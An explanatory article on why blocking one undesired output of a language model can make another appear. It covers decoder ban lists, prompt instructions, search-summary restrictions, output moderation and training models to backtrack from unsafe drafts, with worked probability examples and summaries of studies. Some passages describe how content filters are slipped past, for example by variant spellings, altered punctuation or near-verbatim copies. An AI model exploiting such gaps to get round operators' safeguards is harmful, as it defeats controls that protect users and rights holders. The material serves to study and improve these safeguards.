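# Why blocking one bad output in a generative system can bring up another

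## What can happen when an output is blocked

A generative AI system produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Examples include chatbots and the systems that write summaries above search results. In this article, an undesired output is anything the system produces that the company operating it does not want, such as a false medical claim or a pet phrase that irritates users. A block is any measure meant to stop an undesired output, from withdrawing a single search answer to retraining the model that wrote it.

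After an output is blocked, users sometimes notice a different bad output. Whether the block caused it depends on how the system picks its outputs and where in that process the block acts.

### From scores to words

The part of the system that writes is a large language model. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

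*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer-support system receives the words "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens, each representing an action. Softmax converts their logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating the case, 14.2% for asking a clarifying question and 1.9% for denying the request. The numbers are invented, but a real model does the same arithmetic over a far longer list of tokens.

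A decoder then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Most systems sample instead, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. A system that samples will therefore deny the refund about once in fifty tries. A setting called temperature changes the lengths of the pieces. In the same toy case, Hydari and Iqbal get a 0.1% chance of denial at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at 2.0. The system adds the chosen token to the text and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, so one unlikely choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

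The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing. It can include the user's question, the earlier conversation, documents and standing instructions from the operator. A prompt changes the logits but not the model itself.

Training does change the model, by adjusting the millions or billions of internal numbers (parameters) it uses to compute the logits. In basic training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text. The procedure measures how "surprised" the model was by the real token, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that surprise. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Rewards can affect more of the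 model's behavior than the people who set them intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins largely to the reward for one optional personality.

### How a search engine writes an answer

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its results pages, use a language model as one part of a longer process. The system first decides whether to show a summary. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a summary should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to keep summaries off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics.

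Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. An overview appeared on 13.7% of them. Searches that opened with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "can" got an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. By topic, the rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health.

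If the system goes ahead, it retrieves pages through Google's ordinary ranking systems and gives them to the model to write from, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model may also send out related searches. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A page can therefore reach the summary through a query the user never typed. This may partly explain why, in Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of the domains that overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search.

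A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the summary and attaches links. Google says the summary should contain only information that web results support, and that safety filters and content policies should keep out explicit or harmful material.

### Where a block can act

An operator can intervene at several places along this route, and each leaves the system with different things it can still do.

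The earliest point at which a system can block an output is the query, when it recognises a search it should not answer and shows no summary. Google's May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, about a run of embarrassing answers, lists "triggering restrictions" of this kind among its repairs. The post also describes a block on sources, which limited the use of satire and of user-generated content that could mislead. When sources are blocked, the model still writes an answer from the remaining pages.

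Instructions in the prompt take fewer resources than either, but they are weaker. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that a prompt shapes the probabilities only before the first token, so it cannot enforce a hard constraint. The decoder can enforce one. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes interventions that change the probabilities, or apply fixed rules, while the model is writing. Such a rule can set a token's probability to zero, but the decoder must then pick a different token.

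Training against an output changes the parameters, and with them the model's behaviour on every query, including ones that the operator never considered.

The last stage at which an output can be blocked is after it is finished, when a second program checks the complete answer and determines whether the user sees it. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim, et al., 2025) presents one such program, built at the games company Roblox, which screens both what users write and what the model replies. The operator chooses what happens after a rejection. The system can show a refusal and stop, or it can ask the model to try again, in which case the new answer may be no better.

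### What takes the blocked output's place

Return to the refund request, and suppose that order look-ups have been exposing other customers' addresses. The operator forbids the look-up whenever a message contains the word "refund", but still requires the system to respond. The decoder removes that option and rescales the other three so that they again add up to one:

| Action | Before the block | After the block |
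|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 63.7% | 0% |
| Escalate the case | 20.2% | 55.6% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 14.2% | 39.1% |
| Deny the request | 1.9% | 5.3% |

In about 95% of cases the customer now gets an acceptable alternative. In the other 5% the system refuses a refund without checking anything, which the operator presumably does not want either. Such refusals are now almost three times as likely as before.

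The operator could have avoided this by having the system give no answer, for instance by sending every such message to a human. Search engines can do this easily because they can still show the ordinary links. Google says that AI Mode, a more conversational form of its search, falls back on links when confidence in the generated answer is low. Some of the pages that Xu and colleagues collected carried the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search". The user loses whatever was useful in the missing summary but doesn't get a new false claim in its place.

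Blocking an output can also lead to nonsense, which is more likely when the block removes all the sensible continuations and leaves the decoder to choose among tokens that the model scored as implausible. Even a small risk at each step adds up. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* shows that if each draw has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, at least one is practically certain over 500 tokens. One such token can derail the text because the model generates later tokens from a context that includes it.

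### Substitution, recurrence and discovery

So blocking one bad output can make another more likely. But a bad output that appears after a block may have another cause. Message A is the refund request, and message B is from a customer who wants to change a delivery address.

In discovery, someone notices an error that was just as likely before the block. Suppose the operator withholds the automatic reply to A and does nothing else. The model, the prompt and the decoder still handle B exactly as they did before. If the system then wrongly denies B's request, it was just as likely to do so the day before.

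If one answer to A is forbidden but an answer is still required, the forbidden answer's probability shifts to the other answers. The rise in denials from 1.9% to 5.3% is substitution, because the block made a different undesired output more likely.

A third customer writes "I want my money back". The message does not contain the word "refund", so the rule does not apply, and the system looks up the order and exposes an address. This is recurrence, in which the original undesired output comes back through a gap in the block. Recurrence also happened in January 2026 with Google's summaries about liver blood tests. Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk* reports that the summaries disappeared for two phrasings of the question but still appeared for others.

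A and B are separate only while the block applies to A alone. A new standing instruction or a round of training also affects the calculation for B, so a new failure on B could be substitution.

A block can be well worth having even when it causes substitution. In the refund example, the look-up and the denial together made up 65.6% of responses to A before the block. Afterwards, the denial alone made up 5.3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrongful denial is than a leaked address.

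When a new bad output turns up after a block, it is more likely than people usually assume that the fault already existed, because large systems have many faults that nobody has looked at. When an AI Overview gave a serious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", Google noted that practically nobody had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread. The weakness was presumably there before anyone typed the query. Xu and colleagues give a sense of how common unsupported claims are. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. The pages offered no clear support for 11.0% of the claims, or about 1.4 per overview: for 4.1% the evidence was contradictory or conflicting, and for 7.0% the retrievable text did not address the point. The share of outright falsehoods is probably lower, because a claim without support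 on the cited page may still be true and the team left out social media sources. Even so, a journalist who starts reading overviews closely after a much-reported removal will find more faults, whether or not the removal changed anything.

### The on/off test

You can tell the explanations apart by running the same inputs through the system with the block on and off, and comparing how often the new output appears. The table below applies this to the refund example. It assumes the reworded message has the same probabilities as the original, and that the chance of a wrongful denial on B is 4%.

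| Output seen after the block | Block off | Block on | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of message A | 1.9% | 5.3% | Substitution |
| Order look-up on the reworded message | 63.7% | 63.7% | Recurrence |
| Denial of message B | 4% | 4% | Discovery |

When the output is this short, anyone with access to the model's probabilities can read the answer directly. Longer outputs require many runs. A set of twenty runs on message A would include at least one denial about a third of the time with the block off and about two thirds of the time with it on. A single denial is therefore weak evidence either way, and distinguishing a rate of 1.9% from one of 5.3% with any confidence takes several hundred runs in each condition.

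Everything except the block also has to stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal list the things that can vary between two runs of what looks like the same request: the model version, the retrieved documents, the decoder settings, live databases and web pages, and the way the provider groups requests on its machines. A tester can freeze some of these, for example by saving the retrieved pages and replaying them. Fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes a sampled run repeatable when everything else is controlled, but web pages can still change. When the block is a change in training, the "off" version is a copy of the model that went through the same training without that change. The previous release is a poor substitute because it usually differs in many other ways.

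Outsiders can rarely switch a block off, so they tend to compare results from before and after it, which mixes the effect of the block with everything else that changed in between. Xu and colleagues found short, sharp spikes in how often overviews appeared around events such as the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Someone comparing results from before and after one of those dates could mistake the effect of the event for an effect of the block. Some blocks do have a public switch. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex, its coding tool, without the instructions against goblins, so anyone can run the same request with and without them.

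## Banning words and phrases while text is generated

In the refund example, the operator banned one of four actions, but operators more often ban wording, such as a competitor's name or a phrase users have grown tired of. They add it to a ban list, which contains the words, phrases and patterns the system may not produce. The decoder enforces the list as the model generates text.

At every position, the decoder sets the logit of each banned token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. It then rescales the other probabilities, as in the refund example, which is called renormalisation, and draws one of the remaining tokens.

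### What a ban does to the total

Let *B* be the share of a system's outputs that are undesired, and *b* the share that the ban removes. Suppose for now that everything the ban removes is undesired. The remaining outputs add up to 1 − *b*, so:

new undesired share = (*B* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This is never above *B*, because subtracting the same amount from the numerator and denominator of a fraction smaller than one makes it smaller. But every surviving output, good or bad, becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*).

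Two hypothetical chatbots answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" One is right half the time and the other hardly ever is. After complaints, the operator bans the answer "Sydney" in both.

| Answer | Better chatbot, before | After | Worse chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 50% | 62.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Sydney | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 15% | 18.75% | 20% | 50% |
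| Perth | 10% | 12.5% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Brisbane | 5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| All wrong answers | 50% | 37.5% | 95% | 87.5% |

Both chatbots improve, but users of the worse one may not notice, because its share of Melbourne answers rises from one in five to one in two. The ban removed 60% of that chatbot's probability, which makes each remaining answer 2.5 times as likely. For the better chatbot, the factor is only 1.25.

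A ban can make undesired outputs rarer and still increase the average harm. If each output has a harm score, with zero for the acceptable ones, removing an output raises the average harm whenever its score is below the average for everything the system produces. For example, suppose the worse chatbot's percentages applied to medical advice, where the 60% answer is useless but only mildly harmful (a score of 1) and the other wrong answers are dangerous (a score of 3). Banning the 60% answer would raise the average harm from 1.65 to 2.63, even though wrong answers would become rarer.

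The guarantee that the undesired share won't rise also fails if the ban removes acceptable outputs. For example, a word list that bans "Sydney" also blocks it when it is the right answer, as in a question about Australia's largest city. If the ban also removes a share *g* of acceptable outputs, the new undesired share is (*B* − *b*) / (1 − *b* − *g*). This is higher than *B* whenever the ban removes a larger fraction of the good outputs than of the bad ones. With *B* at 50%, a ban that removes 5 percentage points of undesired output and 20 points of acceptable output raises the undesired share to 60%.

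### Why a token-by-token ban does worse

The formula assumes that the system removes whole outputs, but a decoder chooses one token at a time. In the simplest systems, it never changes a token it has already chosen.

Suppose someone asks a very poor model for the capital of the United States. It starts with "New" 90% of the time and "Washington" 10% of the time. After "New", it writes "York" 99% of the time and "Orleans" 1% of the time. The operator bans "New York".

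The decoder doesn't block "New", because "New Orleans" is still allowed. It still picks "New" 90% of the time, but since "York" is banned, it writes "Orleans" next. The system is still wrong 90% of the time, but its wrong answer is now "New Orleans", which used to appear only 0.9% of the time.

The system can instead finish its answer, discard it if it is "New York", and try again until it gets something else. The original probabilities were 89.1% for New York, 0.9% for New Orleans and 10% for Washington. Excluding New York raises New Orleans to 8.3% and Washington to 91.7%. About 8% of answers are then wrong, compared with 90% when the same ban list is applied during generation.

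A token-by-token ban can't raise the total probability of undesired outputs if every token it removes could only have led to one, but it may not lower that total at all. *AdapTrack* (2025) formally defines a faithful ban as one that preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted outputs. The ratio of New Orleans to Washington was originally 9 to 100. Redrawing the whole output preserves that ratio, while the token-by-token ban changes it to 9 to 1.

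Real models show the same distortion. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral, an open language model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then restricted the decoder to 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the decoder then had to complete 00000, which broke the instruction and which the model would almost never have written by itself. As a result, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

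In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of the same rule on a model that gives the digits equal probability. The rule permits 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but token-by-token enforcement gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

In ordinary prose, blocking tokens can produce gibberish. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write short texts without a given vowel. When the decoder blocked every token containing the letter, the model's instructions for tying a tie gave the fabric's measurements in "unches". By that point "inches" was the natural next word, and the decoder could not go back and rephrase the sentence, so it produced an unlikely misspelling instead. Other texts dropped letters from the middle of words or used Cyrillic characters that look like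 the banned Latin ones.

### The price of starting over

Redrawing until an output passes is called rejection sampling. It is exact, but it takes 1/(1 − *b*) drafts on average, where *b* is the probability that a draft is blocked. That is 1.25 and 2.5 drafts for the two Australian chatbots, and about nine for the American capital.

Longer texts need many more redraws. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing something banned, a 200-token answer needs seven or eight drafts on average, and a 500-token answer needs about 150. When the model is nearly certain to produce a forbidden output, redrawing may never produce anything else. A decoder that always picks the most likely token would write the same draft every time.

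A sampler can get the right result without redrawing if, before choosing a token, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without restrictions, would produce a permitted output. For "New" this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and for "Washington" 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which rescale to the correct 8.3% and 91.7%. For a real text, nobody can compute this chance exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation.

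Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier drafts. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary token-by-token ban. It records how much probability each opening loses to forbidden continuations and lowers that opening's weight in later drafts. After one draft beginning with "New", it would have the right weights for the capital question. It converges more slowly on real tasks, and on some of them 2,000 drafts made barely any difference.

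Matching the model's own probabilities more closely also helps only if the model assigns high probability to good outputs. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, against 12 for the token-by-token method. On another, ASAp gave 69 correct solutions against 363, partly because the token-by-token method happened to favour the model's most likely answer.

Melcer and colleagues point out that these methods differ mainly in how far they go back after an error. A token-by-token ban deletes the last token, while ASAp returns to the beginning. Their method, AprAD, goes back a variable distance, usually to a recent point where the model had several plausible ways to continue. They compared the methods on the missing-vowel task. Four AI researchers rated 25 texts each without knowing which method had produced which text.

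| Method | Quality (1–5) | Keeps to the spirit of the ban (1–3) | Model calls per token of final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no enforcement | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Token-by-token ban | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

ASAp scored low on quality mostly because of the time limit. After 2,000 calls to the model, it had often produced only a word or two. The exact figures are rough, with only 25 texts per method, but AprAD scored a full point higher on quality than the plain ban while using about four times as much computation.

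Going back takes little extra computing when errors are rare. In a second test, Melcer and colleagues blocked invented function names in programs written by StarCoder2, a coding model. In about a fifth of the tasks, the choice of method changed at least one output. On those tasks, a token-by-token ban raised the share of programs free of undefined-name errors from 83.1% to 93.0%, but the share that worked rose only from 21.4% to 22.1%. So most of the time, the ban replaced a program that failed for one reason with one that failed for another. AprAD raised the share that worked to 25.9%, with 8% more computing. Across all tasks, the gain was about one percentage point.

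Newer work by Özgü and colleagues tries to avoid the extra drafts. They collect 1,000 unrestricted outputs in advance, note which ones obey the rule, and train a very small model to predict, from the state of the text so far, how likely each next token is to lead to a permitted ending. The decoder multiplies its probabilities by this estimate. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the outputs were on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than with a plain ban, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The tests covered formal languages such as database queries, where software already tracks which continuations are legal. A list of banned phrases in prose provides less of this information, so the gain there may be smaller.

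*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model by reinforcement learning with the ban switched on. The reward is based on the complete output, so training can make openings that lead to good outputs under the ban more likely.

### Banned text in another form

All of these methods depend on the system recognising an undesired output when it appears. A ban list matches strings of characters or tokens, and the same content can usually be written as many different strings.

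Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often banned words came back in the same form or another form in English–Czech translation. They machine-translated a set of news sentences, banned the words in the output that did not occur in a human translation, and translated the sentences again. In their main test, they listed the banned words in the input of a model trained to avoid words listed there. Only 9% of the banned words came back in the same form. When the team reduced all words to their dictionary forms before comparing, the figure was 34%.

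Banned words can recur in forms that don't match the list. In one sentence with eight banned words, four returned with different endings and one with a variant spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi". In another sentence, an added quotation mark changed how a banned word split into tokens, so it no longer matched its entry on the list.

The obvious repair is to ban the stem of the word instead of a single form. Jon and colleagues tried this and call it a partial success because it narrowed the gap between the exact-form and any-form counts from 25 to 17 percentage points. But in their results, more banned words got through on both counts (22% in the exact form and 39% in any form), and the translations overlapped less with the human version.

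In a paraphrasing test, a strict filter in the decoder banned nearly every content word of the first translation and discarded any candidate that completed one. Even so, 9% of the banned words appeared, presumably because the filter matched particular token sequences and other sequences can spell the same word. The score for overlap with human translations fell from 46.5 to 8.7, so the ban had also removed most of the good ways to say the same thing.

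Filters against copying have a similar weakness. Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a decoder that blocks any token that would complete a ten-token sequence found in the training data. Its list covered sequences that occurred at least ten times in an 800-gigabyte collection of text, compressed into a 1.6-gigabyte index. The decoder never misses a listed sequence, but it occasionally blocks an unlisted one.

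The filter usually made text that would have been a near-copy much less similar to the original, but some near-copies remained. The filter might force a change to only about one token in ten, after which the text could return to the original. The changes included misspellings, different punctuation or spacing, and "&" in place of "and". In 0.16% of samples, the filter made the text noticeably more like the original. Ippolito and colleagues also found near-copies in suggestions from Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, when its own filter against verbatim copying was on.

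Both studies used old models, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The underlying problem remains, because a list still has to specify in advance which strings count as the same thing. A wider list catches more variants but also blocks more acceptable words. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the party game Taboo, bans every token that could begin a word with the same stem as a forbidden word. This forces the model to use synonyms and roundabout descriptions, as the game intends, but it also blocks unrelated words that share the stem. Shorter matches block even more words. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) note in *Antislop* that banning "catatonic" by its first token, "cat", removes every other word that starts with that token.

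The alternative in *Don't Say It!* is to wait until the model has written a complete word, compare its stem with the list of banned words, and go back to the start of the word only if the stem matches. Allowed words that merely begin like a banned word are then not blocked.

### Training a model to discard its own draft

String matching doesn't work for some undesired outputs, such as dangerous instructions, because they have no fixed wording. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, therefore trained models to detect when their own unfinished drafts become unsafe. The model then writes a special reset marker and begins a new answer, and the software deletes everything up to the marker before returning the result.

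The team first showed the model unsafe partial drafts followed by the marker and a safe answer. They left the unsafe part out of the training target so that training would not make the model more likely to write it. After this stage alone, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, reset on just 0.2% of the safety tests. A second stage used pairs of answers to train the model to favour a reset followed by a safe answer over an unsafe answer, and a safe answer over a needless reset that led to an unsafe one. Llama then reset on 49.9% of the tests.

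On 1,033 harmful requests, Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time when trained with resets and 5.3% of the time when trained without them. The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 6.1%. For Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, resets reduced the rate from 10.6% to 6.1%. Scores for general helpfulness stayed about the same. The same automatic classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the unsafe drafts for training and graded the final answers, so part of the improvement could be specific to what that classifier detects.

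Llama's reset rate was far higher than the rate of unsafe answers from the version without resets, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded drafts were harmless. On the safety tests, users would have waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. The operator can also make resets rarer by lowering the marker's logit. A small reduction removed most of the delay and kept safety similar, while a large one doubled the share of unsafe answers.

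Unlike rejection sampling, a reset changes the probabilities for the next draft. With rejection sampling, each draft from the worse Australian chatbot would be wrong 87.5% of the time, however many times the system redrew. After a reset, the rejected draft stays in the model's input, and the model has been trained on what should follow the marker. Zhang and colleagues found that the second draft was almost always safe.

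*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that restarting is wasteful when only one sentence in several pages of text is bad, and proposes a method that goes back to the faulty passage and replaces it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to delete. This number affects more than speed, because if an earlier word led to the problem, as "New" did in the question about the American capital, deleting only the last word leaves the model with the same bad options.

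## Suppressing an idea by instruction or inside the network

Many operators write "do not mention X" into the prompt and rely on the model to comply, instead of filtering words. OpenAI did this with creature words in Codex. An instruction takes a minute to write and can cover paraphrases that a ban list would miss. But it can't guarantee that a word won't appear, as a ban list can, and it can even make the word more likely.

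An instruction not to mention something can make a model more likely to mention it, because the instruction names it. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. The heads and the network add their output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. After the prompt "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", some heads carry information about sheep to the point where the answer begins. This can raise the logit for "sheep", since in ordinary text a word that has just appeared is more likely than usual to appear again. The instruction works only if "do not" lowers that logit by more than the mention of sheep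 raises it.

### Ironic rebound in people and models

Trying not to think of something, such as a white bear, can make it come to mind more easily. Psychologists call this ironic rebound, and one explanation is that people have to keep the thought in mind to check that they are avoiding it.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They released ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids a word and then adds up to 1,024 tokens of distractor text. The distractor is text related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, or a repetition of the surrounding text. The team measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next.

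They report that the forbidden word became more likely immediately after the instruction. Distractors made of related text produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. According to the abstract, rebound grows with longer distractors, but this fits poorly with the detailed results. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths.

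The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Mann and colleagues compared each prompt with prompts that had the longest distractors, assuming the instruction has little effect by then. But those prompts also contain the ban. A word is usually more likely just after it appears in the prompt than a thousand tokens later, so "do mention sheep" might produce a similar curve. The rebound figures therefore don't show whether the ban made the word more likely than it would have been with no ban.

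In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect an idea from the model's internal numbers. Their prompts covered 17 ideas in 136 contexts. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment, and either added nothing, asked it to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one.

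The average probe score halfway through the network, at the tokens associated with the idea, was 0.26 when the prompt left the idea out, 0.83 when it forbade the idea and 0.90 when it asked for it. The high score for the forbidden idea is not surprising, because the prompt contains the forbidden word. A stricter test used prompts that forbade a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming the animal. The scores below are averages across layers.

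| Model | Idea left out | Idea described and forbidden | Idea requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In the strong form of ironic rebound, a forbidden idea would be more active than a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati saw this in a few early layers but not consistently.

They also measured how often Llama named the idea in its answers. It did so in 48.3% of answers when asked to, in 10.0% when the prompt left the idea out and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may be an artefact, because the team excluded answers that broke the ban from its analysis. The forbidden condition has 375 answers, compared with 408 in the others. If all 33 missing answers named the idea, the true rate would be about 8%, slightly below the 10.0% found when the prompt left the idea out.

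The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden idea than answers to prompts that didn't mention it (0.285 against 0.273 on a similarity scale). Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as the idea leaking into the text. However, banning something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the similarity even more, to about 0.30, so the increase may have little to do with the forbidden idea.

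The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be true of the same model even though they seem to disagree about whether models show ironic rebound. Mann and colleagues tracked how a word's probability changed as the text moved further from the ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested whether a probe could find the idea inside the network, and compared forbidding the idea with requesting it. To make "sheep" less likely, a network has to carry some information about sheep, and a probe can detect that information even if the model never writes the word.

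### The same question with and without the ban

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested whether instructing a model not to use a word makes that word more or less likely. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. He used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "A hammer is used to drive in ___", and ran each with and without an instruction not to use that word. With the instruction, he sampled 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in total.

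The ban failed more often when the model was more likely to give the word without it. It failed in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

Rana then separated the prompts by whether the model still gave the forbidden word when it always took the most likely token. Among the 903 prompts whose forbidden words were most likely without the ban, the ban failed on 438. It lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points where it worked and 19 where it failed. Among the 1,004 prompts with the least likely words, the ban failed on only 62, but in those cases it raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points. Part of this contrast comes from the definition of failure, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the word ends up likely.

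Averaging successes and failures together avoids that problem. On average, the ban cut the probability of the likeliest words by about 56 percentage points and left the least likely ones roughly where they were. For this model at least, an instruction helps most with words the model was already likely to use. Banning a long list of unlikely words as a precaution may have no overall effect, and it will make some of them more likely.

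Across all prompts, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. So rebound occurs, but most failures happen because the instruction lowers the probability too little. Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance doesn't explain the failures. Failures differed from successes only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed the output more strongly towards the word.

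Rana suggests writing the instruction without naming the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati's results for described ideas suggest that this won't keep the idea out of the network. This approach might still make the word itself less likely to appear, but neither study tested that directly.

### When the right answer is forbidden

When an instruction does suppress an answer, the model has to say something else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied this in Llama-2-chat, an early family of open chatbots from Meta. They told the model to answer truthfully in one word and forbade a particular word. The model could still complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" correctly when "Florida" was forbidden, but not when "California" was, and in such cases it often gave a wrong answer.

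This is substitution, and the prompt made it hard to avoid. A model that must answer in one word and can't use the correct word has almost no truthful answers available. As in the refund example, allowing the system not to answer would reduce the risk.

Forbidding the correct word cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding an incorrect one. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A thousandfold cut in odds would lower an answer's probability from 99% to 9%, but from 99.9% only to 50%. A model can therefore still give a forbidden answer if that answer's probability was close to 100% to begin with.

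Wang and colleagues also looked for which parts of the network suppress a forbidden word. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, 1,057 components add to the total that determines the next word. The team ran the same question twice, forbidding the correct word the first time and an incorrect word the second, and copied the outputs of selected components from the first run into the second. On average, copying the outputs of 35 components was enough to reproduce the full suppression. The larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, needed 36 and 34.

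These components work in different ways, and some use unreliable shortcuts. One attention head tends to focus on "California" even when the forbidden word is something else. Wang and colleagues exploited this to make the model fail. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered the bridge question correctly 96.3% of the time. When they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability of the correct answer, "California", fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely reply. The team searched for a prompt that would do this, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens by accident. But it shows that an instruction against one word can suppress another, whereas a ban list containing only "floor" would not suppress "California".

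### Training a model to follow the instruction

Models can get better at obeying such instructions. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues told chatbots to avoid one topic throughout a conversation and discuss a related one instead. In their example, a chatbot advising on British universities must not bring up American ones. The test conversations led towards the forbidden topic, and in some the user asked about it directly.

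A language model created the training data by writing conversations in which the chatbot brought up the forbidden topic, then criticising the last reply and rewriting it without the topic. The set had 162,000 conversations. Training on the pairs of original and rewritten replies made the rewritten reply more likely relative to the original. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden topic in the test.

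| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction did not help with the two untrained OpenHermes models. The smaller one mentioned the topic 3 points more often when given the instruction, but the stated uncertainty is 1.3 points, so the difference could be chance. When a user asked about the topic directly, these models sometimes answered in full and then apologised for not being allowed to discuss it.

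After training, the instruction roughly halved the mentions. The test used different topics from the training data, so the models had learned to follow this kind of instruction, not just to avoid particular subjects. Without the instruction, they brought up the topics as often as before. Scores on general benchmarks changed little.

Even the best models tested broke the rule more than one time in eight. The true failure rate may have been a little lower, because the automatic grader looked for any direct or indirect mention, which could include a refusal that named the topic. All the models are old, and GPT-4's lead over the smaller ones suggests that today's strongest systems would do better.

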